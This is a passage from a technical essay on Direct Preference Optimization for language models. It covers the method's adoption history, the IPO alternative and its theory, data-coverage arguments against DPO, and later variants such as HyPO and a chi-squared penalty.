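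Most of the developers and teachers who explained their interest in DPO gave practical reasons. The TRL maintainers mentioned its lack of a reward model. Cerebras researchers, who introduced the chat model BTLM-Chat in *Fine-tuning language models using direct preference optimization*, complained that RLHF involves "complex and costly training of multiple models". They also cited results, claiming that DPO "matches RLHF quality with a simpler training method". Lambert wrote that people loved DPO for its straightforward implementation, and took the ease of adding it to existing toolkits as a sign that the loss was "not universal magic".

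Guides for newcomers have the same emphasis. *Human Feedback Without Reinforcement Learning*, a research summary from the education company deeplearning.ai, presents DPO as a way to avoid a "cumbersome step". Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, credits the method's "performance and practicality" with making alignment research more accessible. Schmid (2024), in *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face*, designed his tutorial for a single GPU. The derivation may have impressed these writers too, but they expected readers to care about hardware and effort.

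In its launch post for Llama 3, which Interconnects quotes, Meta reported that learning from preference rankings with PPO and DPO had greatly improved the model's reasoning and coding. The statement doesn't separate the effects of the two methods, so it supports preference training in general more than DPO in particular.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of deeplearning.ai, gave the clearest praise for the mathematics. In *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter written a few weeks after the December 2023 NeurIPS conference, he called DPO "beautiful work" and said the paper had made him want to give its authors a standing ovation. He admired their "algorithmic and mathematical insight" and thought they seemed to have replaced RLHF with something "simpler and more elegant". But even Ng soon turned to DPO's practical advantages. He explained that it trains one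 transformer network where RLHF needs two, and repeated the experimental finding that it achieves RLHF's objective better than most implementations of RLHF. He also said that Mistral had used DPO for Mixtral, though he didn't report the company's reasons.

NeurIPS (2023) announced on 11 December that the DPO paper was one of two runners-up for the main-track prize. The organizers printed the paper's abstract in both the press release and a blog post by Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, but didn't say what had impressed the committee. The derivation may well have influenced the decision, and so may the experiments. The announcement came after Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, so it can't explain why their developers chose DPO.

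### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO is still in use, usually as one stage among several. Lambert lists four recent families of open models whose developers used it:

| Model | Release | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2, from Liquid AI | November 2025 | A length-normalized version, before a final round of reinforcement learning |
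| Nemotron 3, from Nvidia | December 2025 | Combined with a second loss in one offline stage |

In August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still included the DPO trainer, with an example that trains a small Qwen 3 model on UltraFeedback.

Some of these uses are very different from the setting of the derivation. Olmo 3's developers drew on an approach called delta learning, in which the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. A developer might take the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred one from a model with 0.6 billion. The Bradley-Terry model was meant to describe a rater's choices, but no rater compares these responses.

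The final round in LFM2 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy writes new responses, and a program checks them to determine the reward, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running generated code against tests. Lambert had anticipated in 2023 that such rewards could be a problem for DPO. He asked whether numerical signals such as code-execution scores could be converted into pairs that DPO could use. If not, he wrote, developers would always need an alternative based on reinforcement learning.

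A developer could pair correct answers with incorrect ones and train on them with DPO. But a checker is most useful when it can keep scoring the policy's current outputs, which requires the sampling loop that DPO removed. The loop also needs fewer resources under RLVR, because a program replaces the learned reward model. Some newer algorithms have no critic either, so reinforcement learning may hold only the policy and the reference policy in memory, as DPO does. In that case, DPO saves little beyond the compute used to generate samples.

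To explain DPO's present role, Lambert hypothesizes that it works well in recipes that combine training data from many teacher models, as Olmo's does, but that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model" and finds that it comes up infrequently at the frontier. His own enthusiasm has shifted from DPO methods in 2024 to reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026.

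### Would elegance or low cost have been enough?

Developers' budgets seem to have mattered a good deal in whether they adopted DPO, which suggests that elegance wasn't the only reason it spread, since everyone could read the same few lines of algebra. Lambert reported in 2023, based on many conversations, that the leading RLHF laboratories trained their reward models separately, which DPO doesn't allow. Enthusiasm was greatest among academic and open-source groups, for whom PPO was hardest to run. An equally elegant method that was as expensive to run as PPO would probably have won citations and perhaps the same award, but it's hard to imagine hobbyists using it to train a model on one graphics card.

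A rival loss called IPO provides a second test. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived it to correct a theoretical weakness in DPO, and it needs about as much compute to run. By December 2023 it was available in both TRL and the original DPO code, and Lambert reported that early results for the two were very similar. Developers who cared most about theoretical soundness had a reason to switch and almost nothing to lose by it. Yet the later models described above used DPO or modified versions of it. DPO had a head start, with known settings and successful examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of theory, but it does suggest that a better theoretical argument wasn't enough to displace DPO.

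Low compute requirements alone would not have made DPO spread so quickly. The least demanding way to use comparisons is to fine-tune on only the preferred responses, which requires just one model in memory. Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline also needed little compute, but it failed on summarization. Developers wanted a method that was both light on compute and effective, and DPO's experimental results gave them reason to expect that it would be. A shortage of processors cannot explain why Nvidia, which makes them, used DPO in Nemotron 3. Such a company is more likely to value a simple offline stage that engineers can run and repeat without maintaining a sampling loop.

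Leaderboard performance alone doesn't explain DPO's spread. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023, scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, above the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2. Its developers had tried DPO, seen no significant improvement over their starting model, and chosen a reinforcement-learning method instead. They suspected that the starting model had already gained what it could from offline preference training. Starling also had a different base model and different data, so its score is weak evidence about which algorithm is better. But it was a prominent success for reinforcement learning just as DPO was taking off, and DPO continued to spread.

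Elegance and low cost alone don't easily explain when DPO spread. It had both in May 2023, and library code was available by the end of August, but the surge came in the autumn. By then, developers also had UltraFeedback, a suitable learning rate and, in Zephyr-β, a model they could copy. The derivation may have helped in the months before that by persuading people that poor early results were due to the settings and that the method was worth another attempt. Such an influence on adoption would be easy to miss, because developers seldom write down why they kept trying.

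## Deterministic preferences and the IPO alternative

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a less widely used alternative to DPO, grew out of a criticism of DPO's theory. In October 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that DPO's KL penalty stops working when one response is always preferred to the other, and they derived IPO to keep the penalty effective. Their criticism relies on the same closed-form optimum that had justified DPO.

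### How the KL penalty loses its effect

Suppose every rater prefers response A to response B. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit then needs an infinite gap between the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. In the closed-form solution, the policy's odds of A over B are the reference odds times $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the optimal policy never produces B, whether β is 0.1 or 1,000, and even if the reference policy strongly favoured B.

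People are seldom unanimous, but when a pair has only one label, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. If 80% of people would prefer A and β is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of A by 16. With a single label, the multiplier is infinite, and one time in five it favours the less popular response. Adding raters helps only slowly, since three independent raters would still be unanimous 52% of the time.

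The problem can be less severe in a language model because it doesn't learn each pair separately. Conflicting verdicts on similar pairs affect the same parameters and may average out. But a large network can memorize individual verdicts, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expected overfitting to be especially serious for language models, which have so many possible prompts and responses.

This argument concerns the optimum, but β still matters before training reaches it. Let $h$ be the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response. DPO's loss on a unanimous pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows. Its gradient weakens greatly by the time the implicit reward gap $\beta h$ reaches about 3, which happens at $h = 30$ when β is 0.1 but at $h = 0.3$ when β is 10. A run that stops at this point will be much closer to the reference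 policy with the larger β, although both values of β have the same degenerate optimum.

### Replacing log-odds with win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first wrote down a general objective, ΨPO, that works with preference probabilities instead of rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

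Here μ is the distribution from which the comparison responses were drawn, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds function, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term equals the expected reward minus a constant. The objective then has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds scale puts great weight on near-certain wins. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 on this scale, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. At 100% the value is infinite, so no finite KL penalty can offset it.

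IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$, so the first term becomes the probability that the policy's response beats one from μ, which can't exceed 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with the reward replaced by a response's expected win rate against the reference policy. IPO therefore has a different goal from DPO, and its derivation can't show that it reaches DPO's optimum more reliably.

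Write $w(y)$ for the probability that $y$ beats a response from μ, and $h_\pi(y, y') = \log \rho_\pi(y) - \log \rho_\pi(y')$, where $\rho_\pi$ is again the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The optimal policy satisfies

$$h_{\pi^*}(y, y') = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\beta}.$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side cannot exceed $1/\beta$. A large enough β now keeps the policy close to the reference, whatever the raters prefer.

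A developer could estimate these win rates and maximize them with PPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted a supervised loss like DPO's. They began with the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, averaged over pairs of responses from μ. If μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses, only the optimal policy makes this average zero. Otherwise, IPO can have infinitely many solutions.

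But the win rates are unknown, and the data contain only a label $I$ for each pair, which is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses. The derivation replaces $w(y) - w(y')$ with $I$, which changes the loss only by a constant, even though the average of $I$ for a given pair is $P(y \succ y')$, usually a different number. The replacement works because $h_\pi$ is a term for $y$ minus a term for $y'$, so averaging over pairs matches each response's term with its results against all opponents.

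The proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same distribution. This condition fails when one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak model, as in the delta-learning approach behind Olmo 3.

Each comparison appears in the loss in both orders, with $I = 1$ when the winner comes first and $I = 0$ when the loser does. The two terms add up to

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + h^2 = 2\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant},$$

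where $h = h_\pi(y_w, y_l)$. Dropping the constant and the factor of 2 gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\left(\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

DPO's loss always falls as the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses widens, whereas IPO's loss reaches its minimum at a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. Measured in implicit reward, this target is 0.5 for every $\beta$.

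Holding the policy near the reference also preserves some of the reference policy's mistakes. With β at 0.1, the target gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 148. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference policy favours the dispreferred response by more than that factor, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability close to its reference value.

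### What the small examples show

The difference is easiest to see with two responses, a reference policy and μ that give each a probability of 0.5, and unanimous raters. Counting a comparison with itself as an even split, A's win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. IPO's optimal policy then gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$:

| β | Probability of A under IPO | Probability of A under DPO |
|---|---|---|
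| 10 | 0.512 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |

The two losses also give different results when raters are divided. In the earlier worked example, 73.1% of raters preferred A, β was 0.5, and RLHF and DPO both gave A a probability of 0.881. IPO would give it 0.613. The same β therefore constrains the policy more tightly under IPO, so an experiment that compares the two losses at a single β is partly comparing strengths of regularization.

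Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked their analysis on bandit problems, which have no prompts and only a few possible actions. In one experiment, the data contained one comparison for each pair of three actions, with A preferred to B and C, and B preferred to C. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated every setting with 10 random seeds. DPO converged on always choosing A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the exact IPO solution gives A a probability of 0.448, B 0.321 and C 0.230.

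They also reported that DPO drives the probability of an action to zero if the action never wins. Such actions are probably common in real data, where many responses appear only once and lose. The dataset printed for the experiment doesn't match this description, because it contains no comparison involving the action. But the claim still follows from DPO's loss, which always falls when an action that only loses becomes less likely.

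A larger experiment used 1,000 equally good actions and 1,000 random comparisons, so the correct policy was the uniform reference. DPO reduced the probability of some losing actions to about $e^{-57}$, while IPO came close to uniform once β was large enough. At small β, both methods failed. This is good evidence that β controls how close IPO stays to the reference, but the task favours any method that stays near the reference, because the reference is the right answer. The result is weaker evidence about learning when some responses are better than others.

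The last bandit example has four actions, and no ranking can represent the preferences among them. A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 75% of the time. D beats each of the others 75% of the time. With β set to 0.1, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A. They attributed the DPO result to A's 99% win rate against B.

That explanation doesn't hold for DPO's exact optimum if every pair of actions is compared equally often. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each action's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The scores therefore rank the actions by average win rate, as IPO does. D's average is 0.69 and A's is 0.50, so DPO should favour D as well. The reported result presumably came from something else in the experiment, such as an uneven sample of pairs or training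 that didn't reach the optimum.

### RLHF has the same flaw

An infinite reward gap is a problem for RLHF too. Its reward model minimizes the same logistic loss, so unanimous labels push the reward gap towards infinity, and the exactly optimal policy again never answers B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that RLHF is safer in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which leaves it underfitted, with finite rewards.

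If the reward gap stops at 3, for instance, and the reference odds are even, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 95% when β is 1 and 57% when β is 10. The KL penalty works again because the reward is finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularization that DPO removes. On this account, the reward model that DPO's derivation treated as an unnecessary intermediate step was useful because developers fitted it imperfectly.

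DPO can get similar protection from early stopping, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. A DPO run that stops when the implicit reward gap is 3 produces a policy with the same odds as the RLHF policy in the example. In practice, though, RLHF can stop training the reward model early and then optimize the policy thoroughly, whereas DPO fits both at once and so has only one stopping point.

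A wrong Bradley-Terry model is a separate problem. RLHF and DPO still share an optimum as long as a finite best-fitting reward exists. The paper's Proposition 4 proves this without assuming that people's preferences fit the model. For any reward function, the Bradley-Terry loss equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for that reward under the KL-regularized objective. Every policy with the same support as the reference is optimal for some reward, so a minimum of one loss corresponds to a minimum of the other.

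A poor Bradley-Terry fit therefore counts equally against DPO and RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73.1% of the time, and the pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three the same reward. RLHF and DPO then both return the reference policy.

IPO doesn't use the model, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls it "preference model free". But it still reduces each response to one number, its average win rate. In the three-way cycle, every response averages 50%, so IPO also returns the reference policy.

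The average win rate also depends on how common each opponent is, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses. In the four-action example, A has a higher average than C when all four opponents are equally common. If B makes up a tenth of the opponents and the other three are equally common, C's average is higher. A developer can therefore change which response IPO favours by changing the mix of models that write the responses, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

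### IPO on language models

Bandit experiments are a reasonable way to check an argument about optima, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote that their minimal experiments were "sufficient to prove" the broader claim that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. They left tests on language models to future work, so IPO's derivation needed the same kind of experimental support as DPO's.

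Other papers have continued to infer performance from the mathematics. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reasons that IPO resolves over-optimization because its preferences are bounded, while DPO's implicit reward can grow without limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that IPO "generalizes better because it doesn't memorize" and that it limits the influence of a mislabelled pair. But the shape of the loss can also support the opposite prediction about mislabelled pairs. The gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the gap in log-ratios never exceeds β in magnitude, however wrong the policy is about a pair, whereas the gradient of IPO's squared loss keeps growing with the error.

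Early tests on language models gave mixed results. In early 2024, Hugging Face researchers compared DPO, IPO and KTO, which learns from responses individually marked as good or bad. They trained two chat models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, at several values of β and scored them on MT-Bench. In March, Argilla reported that IPO had helped with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes, and judged the evidence inconclusive.

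Argilla also warned readers to use the development version of TRL for IPO because of a "discrepancy" it didn't explain. Any error in the loss would be a serious concern in such a comparison, and errors are easy to make when moving from bandits to text. A bandit action has no length, but a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the response's length. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) contrast this with supervised training, where developers typically average the loss over tokens.

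Summing log-probabilities over tokens rather than averaging them can greatly change IPO's effective target. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a summed gap of 5 amounts to 0.025 per token. If the code averages instead, the target is 5 per token, or 1,000 in total, which is 200 times as large for the same β. The derivation uses the sum, but a developer who averages and retunes β may still get a useful method, though one with less theoretical justification.

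The test closest to the theory's assumptions used arithmetic puzzles in which a model combines N numbers to reach a target K. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) used a program to determine whether each response was acceptable, so the preferences were deterministic, and its dataset had 86,000 comparisons. DPO needed a larger β to train stably and avoid overfitting on familiar kinds of puzzle, while IPO's accuracy changed little across the β values tested. This supports the claim that IPO is more robust and suggests that the DPO runs were far from the optimum in the bandit analysis, where β makes no difference. The evidence on unfamiliar puzzles is unclear because the paper reports in its text that IPO improved on supervised fine-tuning, but in a figure caption that neither method improved generalization.

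Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, tested directly whether DPO overfits and IPO resists it. They started from a supervised version of Zephyr-7B and used 5,240 conversations for which both people and GPT-4-Turbo had supplied preferences. The MT-Bench scores, averaged over four runs, were much better for DPO at the default β of 0.1:

| Preference labels and β | DPO | IPO |
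|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, β = 0.1 | 6.994 | 5.125 |
| Human, β = 0.1 | 6.722 | 5.484 |
| Human, β tuned separately for each loss | 7.184 | 7.113 |

The starting model scored 6.753, so IPO made it considerably worse at the default setting. With GPT-4-Turbo's labels, IPO's score fell from 6.578 a quarter of the way through training to 5.125 at the end, even though its training loss also fell. DPO's score rose over the same period. After tuning, the two methods scored nearly the same. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* warned, when discussing Zephyr, that small differences on MT-Bench are often within the noise, and a gap of 0.071 may well be noise.

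Devanathan and colleagues found what they considered overfitting in DPO when they used human labels and the default β, but the evidence was a decline in response quality from 6.744 to 6.722 over the second half of training. They measured training loss and response quality, whereas the theory makes predictions about distance from the reference policy, and a policy can move far from the reference and still produce better answers.

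Their tuned DPO run suggests that this happened. Its β was 0.00625, a sixteenth of the default, and its final training loss was 0.219, compared with 0.031 for the default run. If the loss was about the same on every pair, training had widened the gap in log-probability between preferred and dispreferred responses by about 225 in the tuned run and 35 in the default run. The tuned policy, which performed better, had therefore probably moved further from the reference on these pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO's main problem in this experiment was a weak KL penalty.

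The dataset was also a poor test of how well a loss learns from preferences. When Devanathan and colleagues reversed 75% of GPT-4-Turbo's labels, DPO's score barely changed, from 6.994 to 6.984. On UltraFeedback, the same reversal lowered it from 7.225 to 5.928, so the labels clearly mattered there. IPO scored 6.813 when trained on the unaltered UltraFeedback labels, well below DPO, but β had been tuned only on the smaller dataset.

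Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, had meanwhile proposed a fix that kept the Bradley-Terry model. His conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that each label has some chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10%, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the labeled preference a probability of 90%, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 2.2, so the KL penalty stays effective. Devanathan and colleagues tested this too, reversing 5% of the human labels and tuning β for each loss. DPO scored 7.078 and cDPO 7.063.

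## Responses missing from the preference data

For each comparison, the DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses. If the only comparison for a prompt is between A and B, either loss determines how many times more likely A should be than B, but not how much probability they should have together. The remaining probability can go to any other response, good or bad. Coverage is how well the data represent the responses a policy might give. Two papers in 2024 argued that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF does.

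### A three-response example

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues consider a prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. If the policy gives A a probability of $a$ and B a probability of $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

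This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy that always answers A achieves this minimum, but so does one that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time.

The single label makes the preference look unanimous, which causes the trouble that IPO was meant to fix. But the problem with C doesn't depend on unanimity. In the earlier worked example, 73.1% of raters preferred A and β was 0.5, so the loss was lowest when A was 7.39 times as likely as B. With C added, all of these policies have the same minimal loss of 0.582:

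| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.5 |
| 0.088 | 0.012 | 0.9 |

More comparisons between A and B would not help to choose among them.

### Can RLHF produce the same policies?

Xu and colleagues use the example to prove that every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not PPO solutions (Theorem 4.1). The theorem assumes that PPO perfectly optimizes the KL-regularized objective, so it is really about RLHF's optima.

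The first half follows from DPO's derivation, since the optimal policy for a best-fitting reward also minimizes the DPO loss. The second half follows from the three-response example, where C has a reference probability of zero. RLHF's optimal policy only rescales the reference probabilities, so no finite reward can make it answer C.

This second half works only if the reference probability is exactly zero. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference policy gives every response some positive probability, so their equivalence result doesn't cover the example. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) rules the example out by defining the DPO objective to assign the worst possible value to any policy that uses a response the reference policy never gives. An exact zero is also unusual in a language model, because the softmax in its last layer gives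 every token a positive probability.

Suppose instead that the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.01, and A and B 0.495 each. The policy that answers C 90% of the time is then the exact RLHF optimum for a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and 4.11 for C. This reward predicts that 73.1% of raters will prefer A to B, so it fits the data perfectly. No comparison contradicts the reward of 4.11 for C, because nobody compared C with anything.

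The same construction works for any policy that gives every response a positive probability, because such a policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Every such DPO solution is therefore also an RLHF solution, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' proof, and the subset in Theorem 4.1 is no longer proper. The warning about missing responses still holds, but it applies to both methods because a reward model can also overrate C.

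### Bounded rewards and the policy's own samples

Separating the methods requires a further assumption, and the most natural one is a limit on the reward. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a model that fits the data must give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and it can't give C more than 1. RLHF's optimal policy then answers C at most 1.7% of the time. Such limits are realistic because developers often clip or normalize a reward model's scores. DPO's implicit reward normally has no limit, but applying the same limit to DPO would also exclude the policy that answers C 90% of the time. The difference between the methods therefore comes from common practice rather than the algebra.

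The methods also differ in where they measure the KL penalty. PPO samples from the current policy, so a policy that mostly answers C will generate C often and incur a penalty of about 2.25 points of reward each time (β times the log of 0.9/0.01). DPO never samples C, so it can't apply a penalty there. But PPO's penalty protects the policy only when the reward model's errors are limited. If the reward model gives C a score of 4.11, the score outweighs the penalty, and PPO will move towards C.

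### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn these two differences into a formal separation. They measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant $K$ that bounds this ratio for every policy, while their version of partial coverage requires a bound $K_\varepsilon$ only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$.

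If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $e$ on responses drawn from the reference policy, DPO's policy falls short of the best achievable objective by at most an amount proportional to $K\sqrt{e}$. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of RLHF's policy can't exceed $2R/\beta$, so partial coverage within that distance is enough. The limit on RLHF's shortfall is proportional to $K_\varepsilon\sqrt{e}$, which is never larger than DPO's limit and may be much smaller.

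For language models, both constants can be enormous. With some $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the reference policy must give at least one a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. A policy that always gave that response would make $K$ at least $10^{470}$. Global coverage still holds formally, but the guarantee is worthless unless the policy class is much more restricted. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. With $R = 1$ and $β = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which allows the policy to put all its probability on a response that the reference policy gives about twice in a billion samples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can permit exponentially large ratios.

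A looser upper limit on DPO's error doesn't prove that DPO does worse, so they also construct a counterexample. The reference policy again gives only A and B. This time the true rewards are bounded, so preferences are not unanimous, and the policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by the same small amount. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 lowers the probability of each by 9.5%, and the lost probability goes to C. Because C's reference probability is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

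The IPO counterexample is similar. IPO's loss determines the ratio of A's probability to B's, and any probability left over can go to C. The proof gives the wrong value for that ratio (it should be $e^{(2p-1)/(2\beta)}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A), but the conclusion requires only that the loss not fix the sum of the two probabilities.

Song and colleagues concede that their construction would also defeat RLHF if the reward for C could grow without limit, but they consider this unrealistic for a neural network whose outputs developers clip or normalize. The counterexample also relies on a reference probability of zero, though part of it still holds when that probability is only very small. If C's reference probability is $e^{-100}$, a policy that gives C 9.5% of the probability incurs a KL penalty of about 0.93 points of reward, and C's implicit reward is about 9.8. RLHF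 with a reward model limited to scores between −1 and 1 couldn't produce this policy, while DPO's loss would barely reflect the problem. So RLHF has an advantage under partial coverage, but its size depends on the reward limit, on β and on how unlikely the missing response was under the reference model.

### What training does with unseen responses

Training may not find every policy that minimizes the loss. Suppose each response has its own adjustable logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. A DPO update on a comparison between A and B raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. If training starts from the reference policy, with probabilities of 0.495 for A, 0.495 for B and 0.01 for C, then C's probability falls to 0.0065 and never approaches 0.9.

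C can still gain probability, depending on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A 0.1, B 0.8 and C 0.1, C ends at 0.15, because training takes so much probability from B that A and C both gain.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight possible responses. One response was best for each prompt, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. They used small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO gave them low probabilities and learned the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's explicit KL penalty.

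This evidence is useful because the unseen response had a positive reference probability, so the zero in Theorem 4.1 can't explain the difference. But the test was very small, and doubling one response's probability is far from the 90% in the example. A reward model could have produced the same shift by slightly overrating that response, so the outcome depended on how two particular networks generalized.

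Training should sometimes raise the probability of a response that isn't in the preference data. If a network learns from responses A and B that raters like concise answers, it should make an unseen, more concise answer C more likely. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 responses described by 16 numerical features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised that response's probability, because its features predicted its quality.

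In a second experiment, they removed the features and used 500 responses, only half of which appeared in the data. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about whether those responses were good. This result probably depends on the starting policy or the optimizer, because plain gradient descent on separate logits, starting from a uniform policy, can only lower that average. Still, the two experiments show that what matters for an unseen response is whether the network has learned something relevant to it from the responses it saw.

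Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model. They trained Llama 2 7B on a public instruction dataset and then applied DPO with safety comparisons from a different source. Only 55.4% of its answers were safe. When they fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the comparison dataset before applying DPO, 71.8% were safe. They attribute the increase to bringing the model closer to the preference data. But the extra step also taught the model to give safe answers directly, and without a score for the model before DPO, it's hard to say how much of the increase came from better coverage.

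### Adding samples to DPO

If DPO's weakness is that it never measures the KL penalty on its own outputs, an obvious repair is to add that measurement. Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

HyPO still takes its comparisons from a fixed dataset, but the policy also generates new responses, which the training code uses to estimate the KL divergence. Nobody has to label these responses, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic. In the three-response example, where C's reference probability is 0.01, even a very small λ is enough to select the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those that minimize the DPO loss. That policy answers C 1.4% of the time.

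On the TL;DR summarization task, HyPO did better than DPO at two model sizes. With 1.4 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 46.4% of the time, compared with 42.2% for DPO. With 2.8 billion, the figures were 50.5% and 44.4%. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 49.0 for the larger model, compared with 69.0 for DPO. These are averages over three runs, and the standard deviations of about 2.5 points make the result for the smaller model uncertain.

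A test on Llama 3 8B is harder to interpret because the HyPO run also penalized long responses, so the KL term may not explain all of HyPO's advantage over DPO. The original chat model scored 8.10 on MT-Bench, DPO lowered this to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another automated comparison, HyPO's length-controlled win rate was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%.

HyPO loses much of DPO's computational advantage. An epoch of chat training took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO on the same machine. Song and colleagues also report that HyPO's win rate on summarization was lower than the rate earlier work found for PPO. They suggest that their theory may not explain all of online RLHF's gains, and that a separate reward model might generalize better.

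### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang and colleagues argue instead that the KL penalty is too weak even when the algorithm measures it correctly, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Giving 90% of the probability to a response with a reference probability of one in a million adds about 12 to the KL divergence, but about 400,000 to the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the ratio itself.

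Their argument for chi-squared starts from the fact that a reward model can be accurate on average for responses from the reference policy but badly wrong about the rare ones. The chi-squared divergence limits how much larger the average error can become when a new policy generates the responses. Penalizing this divergence therefore makes the policy less likely to favor responses that are rare in the data, an approach that reinforcement-learning researchers call pessimism.

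To obtain a supervised loss, they repeat DPO's derivation with a penalty that adds the chi-squared and KL divergences together. They keep the KL part because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to zero, which would prevent them from solving for the reward. The resulting method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

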